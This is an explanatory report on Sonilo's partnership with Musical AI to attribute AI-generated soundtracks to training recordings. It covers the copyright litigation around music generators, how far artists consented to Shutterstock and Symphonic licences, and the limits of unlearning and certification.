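# Sonilo's partnership with Musical AI to trace the recordings behind AI-generated music

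## What did Sonilo and Musical AI announce?

On October 27, 2026, Sonilo announced a partnership with Musical AI. Sonilo is a San Francisco company that sells AI-generated music and sound effects for video, and Musical AI estimates which existing works contributed to a piece of generated audio. Musical AI is to help trace the recordings that shape the output of Sonilo's models, so that rights holders (the people and companies that own or control the copyrights) can receive credit and payment. Sonilo (2026) gave the announcement date in its October 29 press release.

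Musical AI, a Halifax company formerly called Somms.ai, launched its rights-management platform in 2024 and has since raised $4.5 million, according to the music distributor RouteNote. The platform lets rights holders monitor and control how their works are used, and gives AI companies licensed data and the reports on which they base royalties, according to the site AI Musicpreneur.

The commercial terms are harder to find. Hypebot's *AI Companies Want Independent Music. This Time, They're Asking Permission* (2026), a November 26 trade-press report on Sonilo's dealings with independent artists, gives no price for the Musical AI partnership, start date, list of the models it covers or formula for turning traced influence into money. The index of products and documentation on Sonilo's site doesn't include these details either. Hypebot lists "attribution reporting" among the things Sonilo provides,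 but mentions Musical AI only as one of several companies that have arrangements with Symphonic, the distributor that licensed recordings to Sonilo in November.

The start date matters because some attribution methods work only if engineers build them into a model during training. Sureel, another attribution company, sells one such method, according to *Sweden's STIM built an ecosystem for training AI models on copyrighted music*. Sonilo had already released two versions of its music model by October, so a method like Sureel's would apply only to models it trained or retrained afterwards.

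### Sonilo and its products

Hypebot reports that former TikTok executives founded Sonilo and that the company has $11 million in funding. Sonilo says its backers include the investment firm B Capital. The company opened its service to the public on May 5, 2026. In the launch release, Sonilo (2026) contrasted the service with music generators that start from a written description of genre, tempo and mood. "The information needed to score a video is already inside the video," said Shawn Song, the chief executive.

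A customer uploads footage, and the software analyses its timing, pacing, structure and emotional arc. It then generates several versions of a soundtrack for the customer to choose from. Each is exactly as long as the footage and has a musical ending instead of an abrupt cut or a loop. The beats fall on particular moments and transitions. The customer can adjust the style, mood, pacing or instruments in words, or start from a text description instead of a video.

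Sonilo says its generated soundtracks replace the slow work of searching a music library, trimming a track to fit and lining it up by hand. Library tracks are credited, though, and a television producer who uses one normally files a cue sheet, which lists every piece of music in the programme with its composer and publisher. Collecting societies use the cue sheet to pay royalties. People who use a generated soundtrack skip the library search, which is also when they would have learned whose music they were using.

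Sonilo's range has grown quickly. The company described its first model, v1.0, as a system that takes video as its main input and generates full-length music directly from it. On June 26, 2026, Sonilo announced V1.1, saying it follows the edit more closely, preserves voices already in the footage and lets users direct the music scene by scene. In September the company took its music and sound effects to the Venice International Film Festival, according to a Sonilo release (2026). Music 1.5, a model still in beta, lets users supply their own lyrics, according to Sonilo's site. Software developers can reach the models through an API, a connection that lets one program send requests to another, so the music may end up in video editors and games whose users have never heard of Sonilo.

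Sonilo also has a separate sound effects model, Sound Effects 1.0, which generates sounds such as engine noise and footsteps from a video or a text prompt. One upload can return music and effects together as a single mixed track. In benchmark results that Sonilo published with the model, it beat a rival, Mirelo v1.6, on 27 of 30 measures across two collections of test videos. It won on all 15 measures on Sonilo's own collection and on 12 of 15 on the collection that Sonilo did not build. Sonilo's Music 1.1 also beat Suno v5.5 on 10 of 13 measures in a text-to-music test. The measures include how closely sounds line up with the action on screen and how closely the statistics of generated audio match those of real audio. They do not cover whether anyone can identify the recordings behind a model's output.

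It is unclear whether the Musical AI partnership covers sound effects as well as music. It could, since Musical AI has worked with effects before, in a partnership with the library Pro Sound Effects that AI Musicpreneur dates to May 2025.

Sonilo also calls its music "licensed", which can refer to either the recordings used to train the model or the customer's rights to use the output. Sonilo says that it trains on recordings it has licensed, including material from the stock-media company Shutterstock. At launch it described all output as cleared for commercial use, but its current terms limit output from the Free and Creator plans to personal, non-commercial purposes. The Pro and Premium plans include commercial rights. IndieBots' *Sonilo*, a review aimed at game developers, lists Pro at $14.99 a month and notes that it covers only game teams with less than $200,000 a year in revenue and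 funding. The review adds that anyone who shares a free download must credit Sonilo.

Even if Sonilo licensed every recording it trained on and the customer held a valid licence for the soundtrack, neither would know from those licences which recordings had shaped it. Musical AI's role is to identify those recordings.

### How a model learns from recordings

A generative music model is a program trained on many recordings to produce new audio from a text prompt, a video or some other input. The recordings are its training data, and each piece of audio it generates is an output. SOCAN Magazine's *SOCAN is exploring new technology to protect music creators* uses the word "output" on the principle that people, not AI platforms, create music. SOCAN is the Canadian society that collects royalties for songwriters, composers and publishers.

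Training works by repeated correction. The software converts a recording into a long series of numbers, hides part of it or mixes in noise, and has the model predict what is missing. The difference between the prediction and the real recording is the error. A training procedure then shifts each of the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine what it produces, a very small distance in whichever direction makes the error smaller. With θ standing for all the parameters together, one step is

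θ_new = θ_old − η × g

where g, the gradient, records how fast the error would rise as each parameter increased, and η is a small number that sets the size of the step. Engineers run this step over and over, on a different batch of clips each time. A large model may have billions of parameters, and a single batch can move nearly all of them. To make a model that responds to video, engineers also feed in footage or a description of it, so that the model picks up which sorts of music go with which sorts of scene.

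The finished parameters are therefore the starting values plus the sum of all those small shifts, and the individual shifts can't be recovered from the sum, just as 12 could be 7 plus 5 or 10 plus 2. Even a complete log of the shifts would not be enough to determine how much each recording contributed, because each shift depended on the parameters that earlier recordings had left behind. A model that has already trained on a thousand bossa nova guitarists will change very little when it trains on another, however good the playing, but it would have changed a lot if it had trained on that guitarist first.

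When a customer asks for a soundtrack, the model usually starts from random numbers and, guided by the prompt, runs them through its parameters to produce audio. Every recording in the training data had some influence on those parameters. A producer who samples a few seconds of a record knows which record it was, but a music generator doesn't look up or choose particular recordings as it works, so its output comes without a list of sources.

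Sometimes a listener can identify the source by ear, because a model can reproduce a recording from its training data more or less intact. That seems to be uncommon. *AI-tribution* (Barnett, Pruyne and colleagues, 2026) studied how 26 musicians, media makers and ordinary listeners reacted when they learned which training songs their generated music most resembled. The researchers had a working model and search tool, but they staged the participants' encounters with copies and near-copies because music models produce them too rarely to count on everyone hearing one in a half-hour session. For most outputs, then, listening closely will not reveal which recordings influenced the music, and someone has to estimate it.

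Barnett and colleagues also make a comparison with human musicians, who all borrow from earlier music but can name the people they borrowed from, while the user of a music generator cannot. Sonilo's approach probably makes this worse, because a user can upload thirty seconds of footage of a car on a coast road without naming any music. Someone who types a request for slow bossa nova guitar at least knows which tradition they are drawing on and could look for its players.

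### Recordings and compositions

Copyright law treats a piece of recorded music as two works. The composition is the melody, harmony and lyrics. The sound recording, which the industry also calls the master, is one recorded performance of the composition. For example, Nine Inch Nails' 1994 release of "Hurt" and Johnny Cash's 2002 version are separate recordings of one composition, written by Trent Reznor. Songwriters typically assign the composition to a music publisher and performers typically assign the recording to a label, though independent artists often keep both.

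A model that trains on Cash's version of "Hurt" learns from both his recording and Reznor's composition. If its output has something of the sparse guitar and worn voice but none of Reznor's melody, any debt is to the recording. If the output uses something like the chord pattern and falling tune in an arrangement for strings, any debt is to the composition, which the model could have learned just as well from Reznor's own recording. An attribution system that reports only "Hurt, Johnny Cash, 2 percent" doesn't show whether the 2 percent refers to the recording or the composition, and different people may be owed money for each.

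A licence can cover a recording, its underlying composition, or both. STIM, the Swedish songwriters' society, has set up a licence that lets AI companies copy both to train one version of a model. They must obtain a further licence for the next version. Sonilo's headline uses the term "Rights Holders" for those to be rewarded, which could include both labels and publishers. The distinction matters less for sound effects, because a recording of a car engine, for example, has an owner but normally no underlying composition.

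### Credit, influence and payment

Attribution here means identifying which existing works contributed to an output and how much each one contributed. People in the music business use the word more loosely, to mean the name on a record sleeve, the measurement of those contributions, or the royalty statement based on it.

The law firm Venable (2026) argues that credit, meaning public acknowledgement, matters apart from money because trust in the industry and the cultural meaning of authorship depend on it. Musicians care whether a company has used their work, and for what. Some listeners want to be sure they are hearing the singer and not a clone, and historians need to see how musical material spreads. The correct name, without a percentage, is enough for all of them, as long as someone outside the company can see it.

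Measured influence is an estimate of how much a given work contributed to a given output. SOCAN Magazine describes attribution technology as tools that can identify whether a creator's work has gone into a new output. Musical AI's platform goes further and reports what percentage of a piece of generated audio comes from particular licensed sources. An attribution score is the number a method assigns to one work's contribution to one output. Because a model blends everything it has trained on, the score is always an estimate, and two reasonable methods can produce different scores.

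Payment depends on a contract. If a recording scores 3 percent for one soundtrack, its owner might receive 3 percent of some share of what the customer paid. Or every owner in the catalogue might receive the same flat fee, with the score used only for an annual report. *Sweden's STIM built an ecosystem for training AI models on copyrighted music* describes scoring and payment as separate steps in the Swedish scheme, in which Sureel's software estimates influence and the rights holders divide a licensing fee.

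A company can supply any one of these without the others. Sonilo could list every licensor on its website without measuring anything. It could pay them all a fixed sum without telling customers who they were. Musical AI could supply Sonilo with exact-looking percentages that musicians never see, which would leave them unable to audit payments based on those figures. Hypebot advises artists to ask, before they license anything, whether they will learn which companies use their recordings, how those companies measure the use and how they calculate payments.

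## Does a music generator have to license the recordings it trains on?

In the United States, no court has decided whether a company needs permission to train a music generator on other people's recordings. The answer there depends on fair use, the rule in copyright law that allows some copying without the owner's consent. A German court has ruled against Suno, whose software makes whole songs from a text prompt, but that judgment is not final. Suno and its rival Udio have signed licences with some of the record companies that sued them.

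### Why training raises a copyright question

To train a model on a recording, engineers have to obtain an audio file and store a copy, and the software may make more copies as it processes the file. US law gives the copyright owner the exclusive right to reproduce a work, so each of these copies infringes unless the owner has agreed or an exception applies. Copying a song's recording usually copies its composition too.

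Record labels care a great deal about the copies of recordings made for training because they have weaker rights over the model's output. Under section 114 of the US Copyright Act, the copyright in a sound recording protects only the recorded sounds. A band can re-record a hit note for note without infringing the label's copyright, although it needs a licence for the composition. An AI-generated track that only imitates a record may also not infringe the label's copyright.

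A judge weighs four factors to decide whether copying was fair: the purpose of the use, the nature of the original work, how much of it the defendant copied, and the effect on the market for it. The second and third factors tend to favor the owners, because music is highly creative and developers normally copy whole recordings. However, judges sometimes excuse complete copying if the purpose requires it. Most of the argument is about purpose and market harm.

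### The arguments over purpose and market harm

AI companies argue that training is "transformative", meaning that it uses the work for a new purpose. They say they copy recordings to measure patterns and make something new from them, not to give people copies to listen to. Rights holders answer that the new thing is also music and has the same customers. Film cues generated by a model trained on existing cues, for example, compete with the originals for the same directors.

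The clearest market harm is an output that copies a song closely enough to replace it. Barnett and colleagues found that such copies seem to be uncommon, so rights holders also rely on other kinds of harm.

Music companies claim that unlicensed training costs them licence fees. The publisher Reservoir, which sued Suno in October 2026, argues that Suno's own deals with other music companies amount to an admission that "there is a functioning market" for training licences, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno and Anthropic sued by Reservoir* (2026). Sony has made the same argument about Udio's licences, Complete Music Update (2026) reported. The argument can be circular, because a company that was free to copy never owed a fee. Both California judges who ruled on AI training in June 2025 declined to count lost training fees for that reason. But Stephanos Bibas, the trial judge in a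 case about the legal search tool ROSS, did count harm to a potential market for training data.

The most disputed kind of harm is market dilution, in which large numbers of generated works take sales from the originals without copying any of them. Suppose a filmmaker who would have paid for a library track generates one instead. The library's composer loses the sale even if the generated track sounds nothing like hers. Sonilo's business is close to this example. If dilution counts as harm, companies that generate background music may be easier targets than chatbot companies, because their tracks do the same job as library tracks.

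The US government is divided on dilution. In a May 2025 report, the US Copyright Office said that courts should consider it. On September 1, 2026, the Justice Department told a New York judge hearing the copyright cases against OpenAI that the theory was "deeply flawed". The legal newsletter ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld (2026) summarised the department's two objections in *United States files Statement of Interest in OpenAI lawsuits*. One is that a judge assessing the training should treat outputs as a separate use and leave them out. The other is that a new work in the same genre that isn't substantially similar to the original does no harm that copyright law recognises. In *DOJ Enters the AI Copyright Fight*, Sag (2026), a copyright scholar who has long written about copying by machines, largely agreed with the filing.

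The department also argued that "paid licensing" would put American AI companies at a disadvantage, and that only the largest technology companies might be able to afford the fees (Albanese, 2026, *U.S. Department of Justice Files Legal Brief*). The filing was about language models trained on written works, and it does not bind the judge. The cost argument also looks weaker for music, since even Sonilo, a small company by AI industry standards, says it trains on licensed recordings. But a licence for a stock library probably costs much less than one for Universal's catalogue.

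### What American courts have decided

The two California decisions of June 2025 concerned books and language models, and the AI company won on training in both. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup called the use "transformative—spectacularly so". He compared the authors' complaint that training would lead to competing works to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well would do the same. But he held that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had no fair use defence for building a permanent library of pirated books.

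Two days later, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria agreed that training was highly transformative but thought the dilution argument could win. He ruled for Meta largely because the writers who sued had offered little evidence of dilution. He wrote that training on protected works without permission would be illegal in many circumstances. A label with sales figures and expert witnesses might therefore succeed before Chhabria with an argument that Alsup rejected outright.

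The Third Circuit, the first federal appeals court to rule on AI training, found against the developer in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (2026), issued on September 29. ROSS was a startup whose search engine answered legal questions with passages from about ten million court opinions. A contractor wrote about 25,000 memos to train it, each pairing a question with good and bad answers. Many of the questions came from headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that Thomson Reuters' editors write for its Westlaw service. The trial judge found that ROSS had infringed 2,243 headnotes. The appeals court agreed that they were original enough for copyright and that the copying was not fair use, because ROSS had used them for "a highly similar purpose" and wanted to compete directly with Westlaw.

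The judges noted that ROSS's system "was not a generative AI", since it returned existing text and created no new expression. Suno can point to that difference, but the labels can reply that Suno competes with them at least as directly as ROSS competed with Westlaw. Lawyers expect other parties to test the reasoning soon, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. The main American music cases are outside the Third Circuit, in Massachusetts, New York and California, where judges may find the opinion persuasive but don't have to follow it.

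The next ruling to touch on music may come in a case about lyrics. Universal, Concord and ABKCO sued Anthropic in 2023 for training Claude on song lyrics. The publishers want Judge Eumi Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed the lyrics to 499 songs, both in training and in Claude's answers, according to *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics* (2026) on PayAuthors, a site that tracks AI copyright filings. Anthropic replies that the training was fair use and that its users, not the company, cause any lyrics to appear, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026). Lee heard arguments on October 21 without ruling. At a further hearing on October 30, she called Anthropic's fair use arguments "slippery" and complained that she could not get clear answers about the kinds of output at issue, according to Law360's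 *'I Can't Get An Answer'*.

### The German rulings

European copyright law has specific exceptions rather than a general fair use rule. One exception, for text and data mining, lets people copy works they can lawfully access to analyse them by computer, unless the rights holder has opted out. GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for songwriters and publishers, has won twice against AI companies that relied on such exceptions. It beat OpenAI over lyrics in November 2025, a decision under appeal, and Suno on July 31, 2026.

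The Suno case concerned six well-known songs, including "Daddy Cool", "Rasputin" and "Forever Young". Suno did not dispute that it had used them to train its v3 model, according to Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing*. Fairly simple prompts were enough to make the model reproduce them. The Munich Regional Court concluded that the model had memorised the songs, meaning its parameters held them in a form from which the software could generate them again. The court considered this itself a copy and found that the text and data mining exception did not cover it.

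Suno had also argued that its training was fair use under American law and that a German court had no jurisdiction to decide otherwise, according to the law firm CMS. The court ruled against Suno on both the American training and the music it delivered in Germany. It held Suno, rather than the users who typed the prompts, liable for the outputs, according to Reed Smith's *GEMA notches a second transatlantic AI copyright win in Germany*. Suno must stop using the works without consent, hand over information and pay damages that the court has yet to set.

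GEMA said the judgment established that AI companies need a licence and must pay creators, but the case was narrower than that. It concerned famous songs that the model had reproduced, and a developer whose model never reproduces its training data could still argue that the mining exception protects it. GEMA represents compositions, so the ruling doesn't settle what Suno might owe the labels that own the recordings.

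### The lawsuits and the licences

Universal, Sony and Warner, the three major record companies, sued Suno and Udio in June 2024. The suits were the first of their kind against companies that generate music, according to Crowell & Moring's *Major American Music Labels Sue Generative AI Music Platforms* (2024). Within about eighteen months, the three record companies had taken different approaches.

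Universal settled with Udio in October 2025 and agreed to license a new service. Udio stopped letting users download the songs they generated. Warner settled with Udio and Suno the next month and licensed both. Klay, a startup that had not yet released a product, announced licences with all three major labels that November. Sony has not settled with Suno or Udio, and Universal is still suing Suno.

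Suno released its v6 models on September 9, 2026 and retired the earlier ones. It developed v6 with Warner, the music company BMG and the distributor Believe, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno v6 AI music models launch* (2026). Jack Brody, Suno's chief product officer, said the company had trained v6 from scratch on data that included licensed music and excluded anything from Universal or Sony. Suno also used data on which of two generated versions of a song its users preferred. Brody told Axios that the agreements include revenue sharing but would not disclose the terms (*Suno launches new AI music models with Warner, BMG*, 2026), so it is unclear whether anyone's share depends on how much a particular recording influenced an output.

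Licensing recordings for a new model does not settle what a company owes for training its old ones. In an answer filed on September 1, Suno admitted that it had used a tool called YT-DLP to download training audio from YouTube. Universal and Sony say this broke section 1201 of US copyright law, which bans getting around technical locks on protected works. That claim might succeed even if the training was fair use. On September 18 the two companies filed a second suit over 60,202 more recordings because the judge had said these works belonged in a parallel case, according to PayAuthors' *Universal and Sony labels file a second suit against Suno* (2026).

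The labels also dispute that v6 is clean, alleging that Suno found a roundabout way to train it on unlicensed music (Campbell, 2026, *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright*). Indirect training by any company would make attribution harder. If a company trained a new model on the output of an old one, a search of the new training data would find the old model's songs but miss the recordings the old model was trained on.

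The number of recordings matters because US law lets a court award up to $150,000 for each work that a defendant wilfully infringed. The maximum would be $84 million for the 560 recordings in the original Suno case and about $9 billion for 60,202. Sony has gone through the same process with Udio. A New York judge refused in June 2026 to let Sony add more than 30,000 recordings to its existing case, so in July it filed a new one over 30,117, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Sony Music sues Udio again*.

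Reservoir's suit of October 21 covers 1,050 compositions, including Joni Mitchell's "Both Sides Now" and Johnny Cash's "Ring of Fire". Reservoir could recover $157.5 million for infringement at the statutory maximum, and it claims almost $29 million more for breaking technical locks and removing copyright information. It also wants Suno to surrender or destroy unauthorised copies of its songs, including any held in the "model weights". Engineers can't simply remove one song's contribution from the weights, so such an order could force a company to retrain or withdraw a model.

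Suno faces other claims from the collecting societies Koda in Denmark and SOCAN in Canada, from the publisher Round Hill, and from the singer Jason Isbell and three other artists, who object to its use of their names and likenesses. A fair use ruling on Suno's recordings will not come soon. On October 30, Suno asked the court to pause the labels' second suit until the judge rules on fair use in the first, according to PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit* (2026). The same day, the judge gave the parties until June 22, 2027, to file the motions that could decide the first case without a trial.

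### Permission, disclosure and credit

All of these cases are about permission. A law could also require a developer to disclose what it trained on, or to credit and pay particular people each time its model produces something.

The EU's AI Act already requires providers of general-purpose AI models to have a policy for complying with European copyright law, including respecting opt-outs, and to publish a summary of their training content. Recital 106, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, says that the copyright duty should apply wherever the training took place. *Justice Department sides with OpenAI in publishers' copyright fight* (Constantin, 2026) contrasts this with the American position. Complying with the Act does not excuse infringement, as Suno's case in Munich showed.

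The Act's duties may not apply to music companies. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, the models that count as general-purpose are mainly large ones that can generate language, images or video. A model that makes only instrumental music may fall outside this definition, and one that generates sung lyrics is harder to classify. Even for models that are covered, the Commission's template for the summary includes the main datasets and the most heavily scraped websites, but not a list of individual songs.

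California has a broader disclosure law, AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026 and applies to systems that generate audio. Developers must post a high-level summary of their training data on their websites, including the sources or owners of the datasets and whether the developer bought or licensed them. The law appears to cover Sonilo. If Sonilo's summary named Shutterstock, a musician would learn a source of the data but not whether it included her track.

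Rights holders have learned much more by suing, though few independent musicians could afford to. Universal and Sony asked to expand their case against Suno after evidence from the company showed that it had trained on millions of their recordings, according to Music Business Worldwide's *UMG and Sony seek to add 61000 copyrighted works to Suno lawsuit*.

Neither American nor EU law requires a company to estimate which recordings influenced an output and then credit or pay their owners. The nearest duties are narrower. If a generated track reproduces a protected melody, the company needs permission from the melody's owner. European authors generally have a right to have their names on their works, but a new piece that is only in their style is not their work. American law forbids removing copyright information from a copy to conceal infringement, which is the basis of one of Reservoir's claims,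 but it does not require anyone to credit the many recordings that each influenced a new song slightly.

Sonilo's plan to trace influence for each output is therefore a commercial choice, unless one of its licences requires it. A licensed company also faces less legal risk from the results. If Suno reported that 4 percent of a song came from a Universal recording, Universal could use the report as evidence in its lawsuit against Suno.

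The fair use rulings will still affect how many companies make the same choice. If courts decide that training needs permission, a label or distributor can refuse to license its catalogue to any developer that won't report how it uses the recordings. If they decide that training is fair use, a developer can often train without a licence, and musicians who want attribution will have to rely on companies that offer it voluntarily.

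## What have the musicians behind Sonilo's training data agreed to?

Sonilo has named two suppliers of the music it trains on, the stock-media company Shutterstock and the distributor Symphonic. Symphonic licenses an artist's work for AI training only if the artist has opted in. Shutterstock included its contributors' work by default and later gave them a way to opt out. Sonilo says the musicians in Shutterstock's catalogue consented, but many may have only accepted Shutterstock's general terms.

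### The two catalogues

Sonilo announced the Shutterstock licence in May 2026, the month it opened to the public. The licence covers the training of its v1.0 model. Sonilo did not disclose a fee, the number of tracks or the number of composers. In the press release, which MarTech Series carried as *Sonilo Partners with Shutterstock to Build the Gold Standard*, Sonilo also promised that artists had consented to and been paid for the use of their music in every model it trains.

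Sonilo now says its music models are trained on "professionally licensed catalogs, including Shutterstock", so it may have other suppliers it hasn't named. It gives even less detail about its sound effects, calling their sources "compliant" and warning customers not to read the Shutterstock announcement as a list of those sources.

The Symphonic deal, announced on November 18, covers recordings from the independent artists and labels that choose to take part. According to Hypebot, neither company has disclosed the fee or how many artists have signed up. The number of recordings isn't public either. Sonilo released v1.0 and V1.1 months before the deal, so it presumably didn't train either version on Symphonic's recordings. For now, composers of stock music probably have the best claim to credit for Sonilo's soundtracks.

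### What Symphonic's artists sign

Symphonic (2026) opened enrolment for AI licensing in June, five months before the Sonilo deal. An artist who enrols lets Symphonic look for AI companies, judge their offers and negotiate on her behalf. Symphonic says its standard distribution contract does not include AI licensing, which requires a separate agreement and an explicit opt-in.

Hypebot set out the terms of Symphonic's general programme, which may differ from those in Symphonic's contract with Sonilo. The artist gets 80% of the net revenue that Symphonic collects, and Symphonic keeps 20%. There is no guaranteed minimum, and Symphonic warns that a deal may not include a given artist's music. Enrolment applies to everything in an artist's account, so a band can't license its instrumentals without its singer's voice. Artists can't freely opt in and out during their distribution agreement, and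 licences that Symphonic has already issued can continue after the agreement ends.

Artists have some reason to let Symphonic negotiate for them. A company that wants thousands of recordings is unlikely to bargain with each artist, and few independent artists have a lawyer to read its contract. But an artist who enrolled in June couldn't have known that Symphonic would license her work to Sonilo, or for how much. The companies haven't said whether Symphonic asked enrolled artists again before licensing their work to Sonilo.

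Other companies give artists more control. Ditto Music, another distributor, lets them opt in one release at a time, according to its *AI Music Licensing Program*. SourceAudio, a licensing marketplace that also works with Symphonic, says it shows rights holders the price, structure and permitted uses of each deal before they opt in. Its deals in May 2025 alone added more than $1.35 million in annual revenue for artists and publishers, according to Journal of Cyber Policy's *SourceAudio Establishes the First Scalable, Fully Cleared AI Music Dataset Licensing Marketplace*, so a licensing business can evidently operate while asking rights holders about every deal.

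The account holder may also be a label. A label that enrols its account decides for all the musicians whose recordings are in it. Its contracts with them determine whether it needs their permission.

### Did Shutterstock's composers consent?

In July 2021, Shutterstock began selling datasets of content for training AI. It posted information for contributors on its help site but did not ask them to opt in. Shutterstock says it relied on a clause in its contributor terms that lets it develop new features and products. In January 2023 it added a setting that lets contributors keep their work out of future datasets.

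By October 2024, the datasets included music. Shutterstock made anything it accepted for its ordinary marketplace available for data licensing unless the contributor had opted out. It had announced separate controls for images and video that year, but not for music.

Contributors who joined earlier had little reason to expect any of this. Shutterstock's *Submitter Terms of Service* (2019) gave the company a worldwide right to reproduce, sublicense and sell their work and to make derivative works from it. Shutterstock could argue that this grant is broad enough to cover training, but it doesn't mention AI, and a composer who uploaded a track that year would have expected it to be used in something like an advert.

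Shutterstock said in a statement on its approach to ethical AI that only about 1 percent of contributors had opted out of data deals. The rest may have been happy to take part, but most of them may never have found the setting. People tend to leave defaults alone, so the figure is weak evidence of consent.

A composer using the pseudonym Music1234 complained in *Should we consider a class action lawsuit against Shutterstock?*, a post on a forum for production-music writers, that Shutterstock and its subsidiary Pond5 had sold datasets before mentioning the opt-out. "I don't think any of us knew what 'datasets' were," the composer wrote. The composer also claimed that the law required an opt-in, but that is doubtful because a broadly worded contract can permit a use that nobody foresaw.

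Sonilo is in a better position than the companies that bought datasets in 2022, because contributors had had more than three years to opt out by the time it announced its licence. Some composers may also have separate contracts that do mention AI. For the others, "consented" probably means that they accepted general terms and did not opt out, which they could have done without ever hearing of Sonilo.

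Shutterstock pays contributors an average of 20% of what it receives for data licences, divided according to how much of their content each dataset includes. If Sonilo had paid $1 million for 100,000 tracks (both figures are invented), the composers would share $200,000, or $2 a track. A track that influenced thousands of soundtracks would earn no more than one that influenced none. If Symphonic had collected the same $1 million as net revenue, its artists would share $800,000.

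Shutterstock's privacy rules may also make it harder to credit musicians. The company says it never gives contributors' identities to companies that use its datasets for computer vision (software that interprets images). If it does the same for music, Musical AI could find that a track had strongly influenced a soundtrack without knowing who wrote it, and Shutterstock would have to look up the name.

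Sonilo hasn't said whether its licence includes tracks from Pond5, which sells stock footage and music. Pond5 pays contributors 20% of dataset earnings, compared with 30% for ordinary music sales (Pond5, 2025). When it licenses a pool of works for one fee, it decides how to divide the money. Contributors "forever waive" their moral rights, including the right to be credited as the author. Shutterstock's 2019 terms had a similar waiver. Where such waivers are valid, a composer could be owed money for a dataset but have no right to be credited in it.

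### Samples, co-writers and publishers

Even an artist who opts in may not control everything in a recording. Hypebot warns that artists who use samples, licensed beats or outside collaborators may need further permissions. A rapper who bought a beat online, for example, may have the right to release a song over it but not to license it for AI training.

Co-written songs raise a similar problem. In the United States, one co-writer can normally grant a non-exclusive licence without the others' consent, as long as she shares the proceeds, whereas in Britain all of them must agree. If a co-writer has assigned her rights to a publisher, the publisher has to give permission instead.

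Hypebot describes the Sonilo deal as covering recordings and doesn't mention compositions, but Symphonic says its programme with the attribution company Sureel lets people license recordings, compositions and lyrics. Since copying a recording usually copies the song too, Sonilo may also need permission from the songwriters or their publishers. An artist who wrote and recorded everything herself could grant both rights if her contract with Symphonic covers both, while a band that recorded a cover could license only its performance.

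Pond5 treats every music upload as including the composition, lyrics and recording, and requires contributors to promise that they hold all the necessary rights. A contributor who lacks those rights may have to cover the losses of Pond5 and its customers. But the promise does not bind the owner of an uncleared sample, who hasn't consented to anything.

Musicians are fighting the major labels over who can agree to AI deals. The American Federation of Musicians, a performers' union, has sued Universal and Warner over their settlements and licences with AI companies, according to Creative Industries News' *US Department of Justice approves the proposed acquisition of Warner Bros. Discovery*, a news roundup. ECSA (2025), an alliance of European composers and songwriters, asked all three majors to disclose the terms they had agreed on authors' behalf. It wants AI licences to treat compositions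 and recordings equally. It says songwriters get less than 10% of streaming revenue because of labels' early deals with streaming services. Neither dispute involves Sonilo, but the musicians behind its training data also depend on companies that negotiate for them.

### Why a musician can't take a recording back

A musician who changes her mind can usually stop new uses of a recording, but she can't remove it from a model already trained on it. Symphonic warns artists that training may be irreversible. Audiosocket, another licensing company, says in its *Generative AI Addendum FAQ* that existing licences stay in place when an artist opts out and that trained models will not be retrained. Ditto Music has a similar policy.

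Engineers can delete the audio file in seconds, but they can't separate its effect on the model's parameters from the effects of all the other recordings. The sure way to remove that effect is to train the model again from its original parameters without the recording, which could take weeks of computing for a large model. Researchers have developed faster methods, known as machine unlearning, which adjust a finished model so that it behaves more as if it had never trained on certain data. These methods are usually approximate, and it is hard to prove that they have removed all of the data's influence.

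Releasing a new model may not remove a recording's influence either. If Sonilo built V1.1 by training v1.0 further, V1.1 was still shaped by every recording used to train v1.0, including any Sonilo had since deleted from its files.

Contracts can give musicians another chance to leave. The Swedish society STIM licenses one version of a model at a time, so its members could in principle withdraw before the next version. A licence could also require a developer to retire a model by a certain date.

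### What Sonilo's customers may do with the music

A licence to train on a recording doesn't give Sonilo's customers any rights. Their rights come from Sonilo and depend on which plan they had when they generated the soundtrack. Sonilo lets Pro customers use its music in adverts, client videos and monetised channels. Premium adds film, television, broadcast and games from larger studios. Developers who use the API can also use the music commercially, without a subscription. No plan lets a customer release a track on Spotify or Apple Music.

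Customers keep these rights if they cancel, according to Sonilo's *What happens to my rights if I cancel or downgrade*, but upgrading later doesn't license a track they made on a cheaper plan. They owe Sonilo no royalties. Their rights aren't exclusive, and another user may receive a similar or identical track. In some countries the music may not qualify for copyright.

Sonilo has changed these rules more than once. In August, it listed the Creator plan among those with commercial rights, but it now limits that plan to personal use.

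Customers on the Pro plan and above can download a licence certificate for each soundtrack, which records their plan and the permitted uses. Clients can check the certificate online. Sonilo's sample certificate names no musicians. It has a line for training data, but this only repeats the company's description of its models as trained on licensed catalogues, including Shutterstock. Sonilo can revoke a certificate if a customer breaks its terms, for example by uploading material they had no right to use.

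Sonilo also reports that it uploaded 2,000 generated tracks to YouTube and received no copyright claims. YouTube's Content ID system compares uploads with recordings that rights holders have registered. The result suggests that Sonilo's models rarely copy registered recordings, although the true claim rate could still be as high as about 1 in 670. The test can't detect copying from unregistered recordings, and it doesn't show whether the composers consented.

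### Outside certification

A Sonilo licence certificate is the company's own record of a customer's rights. Developers can apply to Fairly Trained, a nonprofit, for an outside check on their training data. It awards its Licensed Model certification to generative models that use no copyrighted work without a licence, and rejects any developer that relies on fair use or a similar exception.

Fairly Trained treats a licence as a sign of consent. Under its published rule, a developer could presumably qualify with a licence from a stock library whose composers had never opted in. The rule also doesn't require a developer to measure any recording's influence.

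The certification can apply to part of a system. Fairly Trained notes in *Updating our individual model certification* that AI products often combine several models trained on different data, and it requires companies to tell users which parts it has not certified. The music company Jen, for instance, obtained certification for its audio models. A certificate for Sonilo's music model might not cover the software that analyses the video or the model that makes sound effects.

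Sonilo doesn't mention any outside certification on its licensing page. It was not on Fairly Trained's list of certified companies in December 2025, but it hadn't launched its service by then. Musical AI was on the list under its former name, Somms.ai, but its certification does not extend to Sonilo's models.

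## How can a recording's influence on generated music be measured?

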